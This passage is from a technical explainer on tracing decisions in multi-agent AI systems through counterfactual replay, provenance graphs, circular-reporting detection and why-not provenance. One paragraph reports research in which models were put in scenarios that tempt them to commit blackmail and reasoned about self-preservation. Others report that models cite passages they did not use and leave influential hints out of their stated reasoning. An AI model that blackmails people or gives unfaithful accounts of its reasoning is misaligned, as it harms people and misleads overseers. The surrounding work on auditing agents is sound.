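A method could score perfectly on these tests and still leave part of K's case unexplained. Each label identifies a step within one run, but Analyst wrote the misleading note *c* last quarter, and the mix-up began in a newspaper. A method could correctly select s7 without discovering that *b* and *c* share a source.

Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets related to agent provenance and found none that evaluates the complete provenance chain. They reached this finding by applying a fixed rule to a table of what each one covers, so readers can check every rating. However, they coded the table without an independent second coder, and the finding covers only the benchmarks and datasets they reached by following citations.

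A test of the complete chain for a case like K's would need a source with a false claim, several agents that repeat the claim, and a memory that carries it into a later run. The test's builders would have to record the true links at every stage. They would score a method on each link it recovered and on whether it identified the step where the decision went wrong.

### From a shortlist to a hypothesis

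Current attribution tools are more useful for choosing where to look than for deciding who was at fault. An investigator could use them on K's rejection as follows.

1. Write down what should have happened. Here, Buyer should have kept K. Decide whether the aim is to find where the error entered or which check failed, since these may lead to different agents.
2. Run a tool on the full trace, including the inputs to each model call, and ask for three to five candidate steps with reasons. Add any steps where outside text or old memory entered the run, because a tool may overlook an error that began elsewhere. For K, these are s4 and s6.
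3. Read each candidate together with its input and the steps that used its output. In a long trace, the investigator can scan the step numbers and agent names first and open only the steps that matter. CoEvo-RSI gives its model the log in the same way.
4. For each candidate, describe what the agent should have done with the information it had. If there is no good answer, the agent probably inherited the error, and the investigator should follow the input back. If the record of *c* doesn't name its source, Analyst could hardly have known that it came from the same article as *b*, so the search leads to the run that saved the note.
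5. Record the result as a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "Buyer would have kept K if the risk note had said that both reports came from one article."

The last step matters because neither the tool nor the reader has observed the alternative. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) states this requirement in its title. For K, it means giving Buyer the altered note and rerunning the decision.

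## Testing whether an input changed the decision

To test how Buyer would have decided if the risk note had mentioned the shared source, an investigator changes only the note and reruns step s9. A single rerun proves little, because a model can answer the same input differently, and Buyer might have kept K in that run even with the original note.

### Comparing two groups of runs

The investigator therefore runs the step many times with the original note and equally often with the altered one, then compares how often Buyer rejects K. The runs with the original note serve as a control because they show how often Buyer rejects K when nothing has changed, which the one recorded decision can't show.

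*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that automates such comparisons. It can rerun an agent's decision unchanged, force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the conversation or swap the model. It then reruns the later steps repeatedly and reports the change in outcomes with a confidence interval. Shah validated the tool on small simulated processes with a known cause. Shah prefers to judge outcomes with a fixed rule because a model acting as judge adds its own errors. K's case allows such a rule, since Buyer either rejected K or kept it.

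The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. If Buyer rejects K with probability *p*₁ given the original note and *p*₂ given the altered one, each group needs approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² runs.

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

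| Fall in rejections | Runs per group |
|---|---|
| From 80% to 30% | about 12 |
| From 80% to 50% | about 36 |
| From 80% to 60% | about 79 |
| From 80% to 70% | about 290 |

The formula is rough for small groups, so an investigator who expects a large effect should add a few runs to the 12. Finding no difference with 12 runs per group doesn't rule out a small effect, because that many runs would detect a fall from 80% to 70% less than one time in ten.

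Testing many inputs produces false alarms. If the investigator removes each of Scout's ten search results in turn, and none of them matters, the chance that at least one test shows a difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Repeating any positive test with fresh runs guards against this.

### Choosing where to restart

Buyer saw the newsletter *b* only through Analyst's note. To test the newsletter's effect, the investigator has to remove it from Analyst's context at s7, rerun Analyst repeatedly to get new notes, and give each one to Buyer.

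Some inputs affect a decision even earlier, by changing what an agent searches for. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) gave a search agent 1,000 questions that require combining facts. They deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the rest of the search. One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage naming the governor, Linda Lingle, didn't mention her party, but the agent needed her name for its next search.

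Across 23,322 document deletions, a document's effect on the search was almost uncorrelated (−0.026) with how much it helped a model that read it alone. About 36% of the documents helped the search without helping the model that read them alone. But Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared single runs instead of groups of runs, so ordinary variation could account for some of these effects.

Every step after the restart point can also vary, which can make an irrelevant step look important. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated four-step process. Step 2 is a search that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability. Step 4 repeats the search result 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the values from steps 2 and 4, and steps 1 and 3 have no effect on it.

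In the recorded run, the outcome was 1. Rerunning from step 1, the useless step, gives 0.5 on average, and so does rerunning from step 2, the search. Comparing these averages with the recorded outcome makes the two steps seem equally important, because restarting at step 1 also reruns the search. A control group that restarts at the same point avoids this error, since the later steps then vary equally in both groups.

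Mahale instead reuses the recorded run's random numbers in the later steps, so that chance affects both runs in the same way. The useless steps then have an effect of exactly zero. But the search also has an effect of zero in about one run in ten, because step 4 reverses its result and the two changes cancel out. A measured effect of zero therefore doesn't prove that a step had no influence.

Shah instead chooses the latest step at which deciding again would still change the outcome. This rule, which identifies where the outcome became settled, chose step 4 in all 60 simulated runs. Mahale's measure, which identifies whose choice made the difference, gave the search the largest effect in 52 of them.

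An investigator can also vary an agent's whole message. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method called C3, which keeps everything before one agent's message fixed, samples alternative messages and compares the results. To test the rejection of K, the investigator could have Analyst write 20 notes from the same inputs. If Buyer rejected K in response to most of them, the original rejection was probably not due to a chance choice of words in Analyst's note.

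### Removing an input or replacing it

Deleting an input can leave a context unlike any the agent normally receives, such as one where a note refers to a missing attachment. Replacing the input keeps the format intact, but the choice of replacement can affect the result.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models answer from retrieved passages or from their training. They replaced a date in the passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original date was answering from memory. Among the cases they could classify, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the false date was off by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% when it was off by 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% when it was off by 120 to 200 years.

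The largest model tested, with 14 billion parameters, often noticed the change. In about a quarter of its records, it reported the false date but also gave the original and objected to the source. If an investigator replaced the report of the fire at K with something absurd, the test might measure how Buyer handles a strange document rather than the effect of the fire report. A plausible replacement, such as a report of a routine inspection, would make a better test.

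### Removing a source with its copies

Suppose the investigator deletes only the article *a* from the manufacturer's files and reruns the decision. Buyer still rejects K, because *b* and *c* remain. This test shows whether the manufacturer's copy of *a* was necessary for the decision. To find out what would have happened if the newspaper had never published *a*, the investigator must also remove everything derived from it.

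| Removed | Reports that remain | Decision under the two-report rule |
|---|---|---|
| *a* alone | *b* and *c* | Reject K |
| *b* alone | *c* | Keep K |
| *a* and everything derived from it | None | Keep K |

If Scout had also found the article, any two of the three reports would have been enough, so removing each report separately would have had no effect. Only the lineage record would show the investigator that the three reports share a source and should be removed together. The replay can't show this, because removing three independent reports would also save K.

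Even a small leftover copy of the original information can distort a test. Abbas and colleagues at first replaced dates in the passages' text but not in their titles. Correcting this roughly halved the share of answers that seemed to come from memory.

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied long documents that state the same fact more than once, for example in a chart and in the text beside it. They took questions that models had answered correctly and hid the location that the test set listed as the source. Depending on the model, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct. When the researchers hid every known copy of the fact, only 20% to 53% did. So for 41% to 56% of the answers, hiding only the listed location failed to show that the answer depended on the fact. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 questions for each of the four models.

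The answers that survived the removal of every known copy may have come from a copy the annotation missed, or from the model's own knowledge. Yuan and colleagues also point out that removing copies, one at a time or together, can't show which one the model read.

Sharing credit among inputs solves part of the problem. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, considers adding the inputs in every possible order and, for each order, credits the input that changes the outcome. Under Buyer's rule, that is always the second report to arrive. With *b* and *c* on file, each report comes second in half of the orders and gets half the credit, whereas removing them one at a time makes each look fully responsible. With three reports, each gets a third of the credit, but removing them one at a time gives each zero. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent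 Systems* (2026) gives a similar example in which three agents give the same perfect answer, so removing any one changes nothing.

The number of combinations to test doubles with each added input, so Shah's tool estimates the values from a sample of input orderings. The Shapley value also treats *b* and *c* as separate contributors. Grouping them by origin first would give all the credit to *a*.

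Grouping depends on a complete record of links. When Zhao and colleagues dropped 1% of the links from the record their memory-repair software used, the software failed to withdraw 17.7% of the material it should have withdrawn. In a replay, one missed copy of *a* could leave Buyer with enough reports to reject K, and the investigator would then wrongly conclude that the article didn't matter.

### What prevents a faithful replay

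Repeating a step requires the same model, instructions, tool descriptions and message history. Some of these may have changed since the decision, and some tools are unsafe to run twice.

| Obstacle | Example from supplier K | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Retired or changed model | The provider no longer offers the version Analyst used | Run both groups on the current version and limit the conclusion to it |
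| Live web page | The newspaper has corrected *a* | Supply the saved text |
| Tool with side effects | Buyer's tool sends K a second rejection notice | Use a substitute that returns the recorded response |
| Timing between agents | Buyer decides before a late message from Analyst arrives | Deliver messages in the recorded order |

Saved responses cover only the calls the agents originally made. If Scout writes a different query after the change, the investigator has no saved response for it and needs a saved copy of the search index to produce one. Shah used simulated tools in the demonstrations and left real tools with side effects for later work.

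Keeping the model's name and settings the same doesn't guarantee the same output. Even self-hosted models, which no provider can change unannounced, can give inconsistent results under identical settings, according to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025). Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable token, doesn't remove the variation. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different outputs. The outputs first diverged at the 103rd token.

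The outputs differed because the number of requests the server processed together varied, which slightly changed its arithmetic. Software that gives the same result for any batch size reduced the 80 different outputs to one, but a replay using this software is valid only with the same hardware and software versions.

The variation affects close decisions most. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured it on several types of processor and found negligible changes in word probabilities near 0 or 1, but significant ones between 0.2 and 0.8. Long outputs also vary more than short ones, according to earlier work reviewed in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Analyst's risk note would therefore be harder to reproduce than a one-word verdict from Buyer. Alternating the original and altered runs keeps a change in the provider's system from affecting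 only one group.

### Cheaper estimates of influence

Context attribution estimates which parts of a context affected an output without generating many new ones. The simplest method removes one part and calculates how much less probable the recorded output becomes. For an output *Y*, a context *C* and a part *c*ᵢ, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines the score as

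*s*ᵢ = log *p*(*Y* | *C*) − log *p*(*Y* | *C* without *c*ᵢ).

If removing a report lowers the probability of "reject" from 0.8 to 0.3, the score is about 0.98. If the probability falls only to 0.7, the score is about 0.13. Detecting this smaller effect would otherwise take 580 runs, but two calculations are enough when Buyer's model writes its verdict immediately and the operator can read its probabilities.

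The shortcut works less well for a long risk note. Without *c*, the model might be unlikely to write Analyst's exact sentences but still likely to make the same claim in other words. Scoring a recorded output also doesn't show what later agents would have done with a new one.

ContextCite (2024) removes random combinations of passages and fits a simple statistical model to predict how each passage affects the output. Testing each token of a 10,000-token prompt separately takes 10,000 calculations. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates all the effects with a number of calculations proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε, where ε is the acceptable error. That number doesn't grow with prompt length, though each calculation takes more work than an ordinary one. The guarantee assumes that complicated interactions between parts of the prompt have little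 effect, and the researchers tested the method on a model with only one billion parameters.

Most such methods examine one output and its immediate context. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces a claim back through several turns of a conversation. It finds the three earlier turns that seem most relevant, then repeats the search for each of them until it reaches something the user or operator wrote. When it reaches a tool result, it moves to the call that produced that result.

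In one example, an airline's agent told a customer that travel insurance would cover a full refund. Ordinary attribution pointed to the message confirming the cancellation, which didn't mention insurance. The repeated search found the customer's health reason and the insurance entry in an earlier tool result. Across four models, the repeated search raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%. Language models wrote the reference answers, and people checked a sample.

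Tang and colleagues' program can use one model to read a conversation that another model wrote. This helps when the agent's own model can't be inspected, but the scores then describe the reading model's behaviour, not the agent's. For K, the search could go from the risk note to *c* but would need a recorded link to continue to *a*.

Methods that remove one part of the input at a time have the same problem with copies. Methods that use attention, the weights a model gives to earlier words, can make a different error. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that they divide the credit among overlapping passages.

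### Matching text to sources

LMLineage, the matching program by Hou and colleagues, needs even less computing time because it never reruns the agent's model. On one graphics processor it took about 12 seconds per answer, while comparing an answer with every source sentence took more than 200. The test set has only 71 labelled sentences, all from answers to ten questions in Chinese, and a language model helped to label them.

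A close match between an output and a source shows that they say similar things, but not that the model used the source. If Analyst writes "K had a fire in March", the sentence may match the newsletter more closely than the memory note because the newsletter uses the same words. The model could have relied on the note, on both or on its training. A matching program would give the same result if the newsletter had never entered Analyst's context, so it should compare the output only with texts that the trace shows the model received.

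The program's confidence values have the same limitation. If a sentence has a similarity of 0.72 to its most similar source, the program assigns 72% to that source and 28% to the model's own knowledge. The 28% is just what is left over from comparing the texts and doesn't measure what the model knew.

Matching also misses influence when the output's wording doesn't resemble the input's. The passage about Linda Lingle changed the agent's search but didn't contain the answer. Buyer's verdict of "reject" depended on both the newsletter and the memory note, although it resembles neither. Matches are still useful for choosing which inputs to remove first in a replay.

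### What agents say about their reasons

Asking the agent which inputs it used takes the least effort. But Lin and colleagues' tests showed that the passages a model names may not be enough to reproduce its answer. Citations can also be unreliable. In Abbas and colleagues' main tests, the six models answered from memory in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases the researchers could classify. The four largest models still attached a citation to 89% to 100% of those answers, about as often as when they used the passages.

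Abbas and colleagues had removed the original dates from every passage, so none of these citations could support the answer. Even so, an automated checker that judges whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying which answers came from the model's memory. Leave-one-out attribution scored between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing the model's probabilities at the disputed word with and without the passages scored 0.79 on average. Abbas and colleagues consider even this method too inaccurate to act on, because it measures what the model knew rather than what it used. The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for larger commercial systems.

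A model's written reasoning can include statements that have little effect on its decision and leave out inputs that change it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had models continue their reasoning many times from selected points. In scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on what the model did. In other tests, hints changed the answer although the reasoning never mentioned them. The hints' influence built up gradually during the reasoning and persisted after the researchers removed them.

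An agent's written reasoning can contain information from an input. If the investigator removes the newsletter from Analyst's context but keeps the reasoning that Analyst wrote after reading it, the test may underestimate the newsletter's effect. The replay has to discard that reasoning and let the model reason again.

Agents' explanations can still suggest what to test. *Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes replacing one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory statement and rerunning the agent from there. If the answer stays the same, the stated step may not have determined it. Macar and colleagues found that inserting text the model hadn't written had small and unstable effects in decision tasks, so sampling new reasoning from the model is more reliable.

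Buyer might explain that it rejected supplier K because two independent reports confirmed a fire. If Buyer rejects K about as often with the altered note as with the original, the reports' independence was probably not the reason.

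## Finding reports that share one source

Buyer's rule requires two reports because two sources are less likely to make the same mistake than one is to make it alone. This is true only if neither copied the other. In circular reporting, several sources seem to confirm a claim, but all of them derive from one. This usually happens by accident, when writers repeat one another, but people also do it deliberately to make a claim look well supported.

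### Two documented cases

Randall Munroe named one form of circular reporting in 2011, in xkcd's *Citogenesis*, a comic strip about Wikipedia. In the strip, someone types an invented fact into Wikipedia, a hurried writer repeats it in an article, and an editor adds the article to Wikipedia as the source. A false nickname for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, spread in the same way:

1. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, an American student, edited Wikipedia's coati article as a joke. He wrote that people also called the animal the "Brazilian aardvark".
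2. British newspapers repeated the name, including the *Telegraph* in 2010. It also appeared in a book from a university press.
3. By 2014 the Wikipedia article still gave the name and cited the *Telegraph* as evidence.

That year, the *New Yorker* reported that a web search found no use of the name before Breves's edit. A reader who checked the encyclopedia against the newspapers would have found that they agreed.

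The intelligence case concerns a supposed sale of uranium to Iraq:

1. Someone forged papers describing a deal in which Niger would sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium a year.
2. Italy's military intelligence service told the CIA of such a deal in October 2001, and again in February and March 2002. The February report included the supposed wording of the agreement.
3. In October 2002 an Italian journalist, who had obtained the papers separately, gave copies to the US embassy in Rome.
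4. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that the papers were not authentic. The CIA later concluded that the Italian reports rested on the same forgeries.

American analysts therefore had three intelligence reports and a set of documents that seemed to confirm them, but all of these came from one forger's work. The British government said its own claim about African uranium came from other intelligence, and an official review accepted this in 2004.

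### What double counting does to a probability

Suppose that one in ten suppliers with K's profile has had a recent fire, and that a report of a fire is four times as likely if the fire happened. Before the report, the odds of a fire are 1 to 9. The report multiplies the odds by four, giving 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

If Buyer counts the same report more than once, it multiplies the odds by four each time. Counting it twice gives odds of 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. Counting it three times gives odds of 64 to 9, a probability of 64/73, or 88%. Buyer would go from thinking a fire unlikely to being fairly sure of one without learning anything new.

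Reports with a common source are not always worthless copies. Two writers may read the same accident file and notice different things in it. For *n* measurements in which every pair has correlation ρ, *SCAFFOLD* (2026) gives the equivalent number of independent ones as

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

Three exact copies (ρ = 1) count as one independent report, and three reports with a correlation of 0.5 count as one and a half. *SCAFFOLD* cautions that the formula doesn't apply directly when ρ is unknown, as it usually is with news.

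### How sensor networks handle it

Networks of sensors that track an object and exchange estimates of its position can count the same measurement more than once. Engineers call this data incest or rumour propagation. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two estimators that pass a single estimate back and forth, each time combining the estimate they receive with the one they already have as if the two were independent. Their calculated uncertainty shrinks towards zero, although there was only ever one measurement. If they combine estimates in the standard way, the calculated variance falls to 1/13 of its true value after six messages.

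One remedy is to track which measurements went into each estimate and cancel the overlap. *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning* (2020) gives the rule for two sensors: multiply their probability distributions, then divide by the distribution based on the information they have in common. The same rule works for the odds of a fire at K. The newsletter *b* and the memory note *c* each give odds of 4/9, and the article *a* behind both also gives 4/9, so the combined odds are

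(4/9 × 4/9) ÷ 4/9 = 4/9.

The probability stays at 31%. If *b* and *c* had nothing in common except the starting odds of 1/9, Buyer would divide by 1/9 instead and get odds of 16/9, or a probability of 64%.

This method is exact, but every estimate has to carry a list of the measurements behind it, and combining estimates requires working out which measurements they share. The 2020 paper calls this "usually computationally heavy". In large networks the nodes generally can't calculate how their estimates depend on one another, according to *Low-Dimensional Topology of Information Fusion* (2014).

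Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published an alternative in 1997, covariance intersection, for cases where nobody knows the overlap. In the simplest form, with two estimates whose variances along one direction are *P*₁ and *P*₂, the combined variance *P* satisfies

1/*P* = ω/*P*₁ + (1 − ω)/*P*₂,

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. Ordinary fusion of independent estimates adds 1/*P*₁ and 1/*P*₂ in full. Because covariance intersection's weights sum to one, a copy can't add certainty. The result never understates the true uncertainty, whatever the overlap, as long as neither input understated its own.

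Suppose one camera locates an object with a variance of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and another camera has these variances reversed. With ω = ½, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions. If the cameras were independent, the correct variance would be 0.9, so the method would lose half the precision. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) considers the loss modest and recommends the method when sensors have no way to exchange only their new information.

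The loss is worse for Buyer, because weighting the odds in the same way still gives 4/9 whether it has two reports or twenty. Copied reports would never mislead it, but no number of independent witnesses could persuade it that a fire was real. A purchasing system needs some record of who copied whom to tell these cases apart.

### AI systems citing one another

AI systems now write many of the pages that other AI systems read. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment. About 16% of the sources the four systems cited appeared to be AI-generated. An AI-generated page can be accurate but may not show where the model got its claims.

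Models may also favour their own work. *RAG Collapse* (2026) tested models whose web searches returned pages the same models had written from their earlier answers. The models cited those pages more often than the original references, even after the researchers allowed for page quality.

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia generated by xAI's software, could produce this kind of false agreement. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* relays an analysis by Alexios Mantzarlis which found that most of Grokipedia copies or lightly paraphrases Wikipedia, so a research agent that cites both for one fact may have two links but only one source. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that the *Guardian* found Grokipedia content in answers from GPT-5.2, and that it has also appeared in Claude's. Storyboard18 cites counts by the search-marketing firm Ahrefs, which found references to Grokipedia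 in about 8,600 Gemini answers and 7,700 Copilot answers, but only two from Perplexity. Grokipedia was still a minor source overall, according to a report in *The Verge* quoted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*.

### Do models count copies as confirmation?

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested a model on 80 false claims about invented people. The model read either one report of a claim or three identical reports under different outlets' names, then judged whether the claim was true.

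| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they reprint one story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted. The two smaller models treated copies as confirmation, and the note made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the note by rejecting every claim, including the true ones. A model that counted sources would have treated the three reprints as one report and accepted about 64%. An agent given lineage information may therefore take it as a warning and reject sound evidence.

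*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested heavily discounted exact repetition, and that Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. But *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models checking medical claims gave too much weight to several papers from one clinical trial, even when they could tell that the papers shared it.

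Combining agents' answers in ordinary code doesn't avoid the problem. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had agents extract an estimate from the same document up to 32 times, then combined the results as if they were independent. The stated range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32, because the range had become too narrow.

### False consensus in groups

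Agents that talk to one another can spread a single error through a whole group. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) showed each of five agents part of a story in which characters move an object several times. Together, the agents had enough information to work out where the object ended up. The researchers ran 120 stories with each of three models. When all five agents were honest, the majority found the right place in 72.5% of runs. When one key witness lied, a majority of the other four found it in 14.2% of runs.

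Yan and colleagues also traced statements back to the testimony they relied on. By the third round of discussion, agents that had only the false testimony had received it through chains averaging 2.7 messages, compared with 1.3 for agents that had only the true testimony. Honest agents were relaying the lie to one another, so it no longer depended on the liar being present. In a test with GPT-5.5, the key witness left before the discussion began. The others found the right place in 93 of 120 runs if the witness had said nothing useful, but in only 37 if it had made a false statement.

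Three outside observers who read the finished discussion settled on the wrong place in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants, but they found the right place about as often, in 32 runs compared with 31.

Agents can reach a false consensus without exchanging any messages if they all read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), five analysts separately read the same feed of posts. Each post was true, but the selection suggested a rumour that none of the posts established. More than half of the 1,090 rumours still passed, whether the five analysts took a majority vote or a judge model reviewed their reports alongside the feed.

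### Counting the roots

An investigator can use a provenance graph to find how many separate sources a claim has.

1. Write down the claim and list the reports that make it. Trace one claim at a time, because a report can take its facts from several places.
2. Follow the Derive edges back from each report until the record ends. Mark any link that someone inferred afterwards.
3. Label each end point. A root is an item whose author observed the event or measured something directly. A dead end is an item whose sources nobody recorded.
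4. Count the distinct roots. If there are dead ends, give a range, because each one might be a new source or might lead to a root already on the list.
5. Flag loops. If the graph keeps versions of a page apart, it contains no literal circle, so look for a path that passes through two versions of the same item. The coati's nickname leads from Wikipedia in 2014 to the *Telegraph* in 2010 and back to Wikipedia in 2008.

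Suppose the manufacturer has *a*, *b* and *c* on file. The number of sources it finds depends on which links its record contains, and the probability of a fire changes with that number.

| Links in the record | Apparent sources | Probability of a fire |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 88% |
| *c* came from *a* | 2 | 64% |
| *b* and *c* came from *a* | 1 | 31% |

With both links, K has one source and Buyer's rule keeps it. Strictly, the article is a dead end, since the manufacturer doesn't know whom the newspaper spoke to. That doesn't raise the count, because whatever lay behind *a* reached the other two only through *a*. The 31% is also what Buyer should have believed before anyone checked. Since everything rests on one article, the investigator knows which text to read closely.

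If the link from *b* to *a* is missing because the newsletter company doesn't share its logs, the range is one to two. Buyer could then delay the decision until someone finds a source that clearly doesn't depend on the article.

Counting each root once can also be too strict. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a puzzle with a hidden yes-or-no answer, two sources and three reports from each, every report being right 65% of the time. They calculated the exact probability of each answer and compared it with what models said. When the errors in a source's three reports were independent, telling Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to use only one report per source made their answers less accurate, although both followed the instruction almost perfectly. The same instruction helped Claude Haiku 5.5 when a source's reports always agreed, and hurt it when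 their errors were independent. So if the newsletter's writer had also called the fire service, that call should count as a separate root.

When agents discuss a question as a group, every message reaches every agent, so all the votes appear to depend on one another and investigators need a further test. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes altering the discussion and treating the votes that change as derivative. An investigator could replay the discussion without an early, confident message and see which agents still reach the same conclusion.

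### What the count misses

A root count depends on recorded links, but writers often leave out their sources. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English news articles for near-identical text and linked 18.9% of them to a copy from another outlet. They consider this a minimum because their sample left out most of the collection.

Software can look for missing links by comparing texts, but a rule like Buyer's leaves little room for error. Metales and colleagues' program, which looks for shared runs of five words, recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints. If someone plants a false story and ten outlets reprint it, the chance that the program misses at least one is

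1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57%.

If even one copied report isn't recognized as a copy, it looks like a second source. In one simulation, a rule that required two sources accepted 57% of the copied lies, and whoever planted a lie could raise its chance of being accepted by sending out more copies.

This kind of program fails on paraphrased text. Three models each reworded 200 articles, and the program linked none of the 600 rewrites to its original. A second test checked how many of the names, numbers and quotations in a later report were new. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But when journalists had reworked a shared source themselves, it caught only 17% of the cases, because journalists usually add details of their own. The test might connect *b* to *a*, since an agent wrote the newsletter. *c* would probably be harder to connect, because a one-line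 memory note contains few details to compare.

Bara argues that no method can always tell from the reports alone which ones share a source, since two witnesses may independently write the same sentence and one witness's account may circulate in very different words. In Bara's experiment, the number of groups identified by a matching program shifted by 1.4 on average when the form of the reports changed, but by only 0.04 when the true number of sources changed fourfold.

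The hardest case is agents that make the same mistake separately. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The cause may be shared training data or a shared base model, which a graph of messages and documents doesn't show. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) shows mathematically that if all the agents depend on the same internal representation of a problem, adding more agents can't reduce the error rate below a certain minimum. In that case, no statistic calculated from their answers can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one.

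Suppose Scout and Analyst run on the same model, and each reads a fire service's list in which K's name appears beside another firm's entry. Both might wrongly report a fire at K. The graph would show that two agents read the document separately, so an investigator might take their agreement as confirmation. Recording which model made each call would at least show that both readings came from the same model. Switching Analyst to another company's model might help, but Kim and colleagues found that accurate models' errors are highly correlated even across providers. Calling K's factory would be a better check.

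## Explaining what the system failed to do

Nobody called K's factory, and Buyer never read the delivery record *d*, which would have cleared K. Tracing the rejection backwards reveals neither omission, because a trace contains only events that happened. An investigator who asks why *d* never reached Buyer has no event to trace back from.

The record *d* may be missing from Scout's log because it wasn't in the tool's index, because the tool found it and dropped it, or because Scout received it but the software didn't log it. To tell which happened, the investigator needs the rules the software followed and the data it could have used.

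Questions about what a system failed to do are common. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2014), in *Diagnosing Missing Events in Distributed Systems with Negative Provenance*, read two months of posts on three mailing lists for people who run networks or write software for them. Of the 94 posts about a fault, 67 first described something that had failed to happen, such as a missing reply. The share ranged from 52% to 83% across the lists, and more of these discussions than of the others ended without a clear cause. Agent failures may follow a similar pattern, since most of the failed customer-service runs that Naagarajan and Streif studied ended with the agent giving up.

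### Two answers from databases

Why-not provenance explains why an expected result is missing. Database researchers developed two versions of it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2008), in *On the provenance of non-answers to queries over extracted data*, look for additions or changes to the data that would have produced the result. Chapman and Jagadish (2009), in *Why not?*, instead look for the query operation that removed the expected item.

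Suppose Scout's search tool scores each document as 0.6 × match + 0.4 × recency, where match and recency each run from 0 to 1, and returns the ten highest-scoring documents.

| Document | Match | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth result | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| *d*, ranked 14th | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

If the other documents stayed the same, *d* needed a score above 0.62 to enter the top ten. Either a recency above 0.35 or a match above 0.90 would have been enough. A newer audit might have reached that recency. *d* might have reached that match if its summary had used the word "disruption" from Scout's query, though a record of normal deliveries would be unlikely to include that word.

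Removing any four of the 13 documents ahead of *d* would also have worked, and there are 715 ways to choose four. The investigator has to decide which changes are realistic. K could have published a newer audit, but nobody could have removed four unrelated web pages. Choosing is harder when a query calculates totals or averages, because infinitely many values may give the required result. Herschel and Hernández's *Explaining Missing Answers to SPJUA Queries* describes Artemis, a system for such queries that generates a correct, finite and, when possible, minimal set of explanations.

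Chapman and Jagadish's question has a shorter answer. Following *d* forwards through the tool shows that it was in the index, received a score and ranked 14th, so the limit of 10 removed it. A limit of 14 would have kept it. This answer identifies a setting that someone can change, but it doesn't explain why a useful record ranked below 13 others.

Naming one operation can also be misleading if another would have removed the item anyway. Suppose the tool drops records more than a year old after applying the cut-off, and *d* is 14 months old. Raising the limit to 14 would still not return *d*. If the tool checked the age first, the same method would name the age filter and not the cut-off. Diestelkämper, Lee and colleagues (2021) give an example in which New York is missing from the result of a query that unpacks one of two nested lists of addresses. Switching to the other list isn't enough,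 because none of its New York entries is recent enough to pass a filter, so the explanation has to include both the unpacking and the filter.

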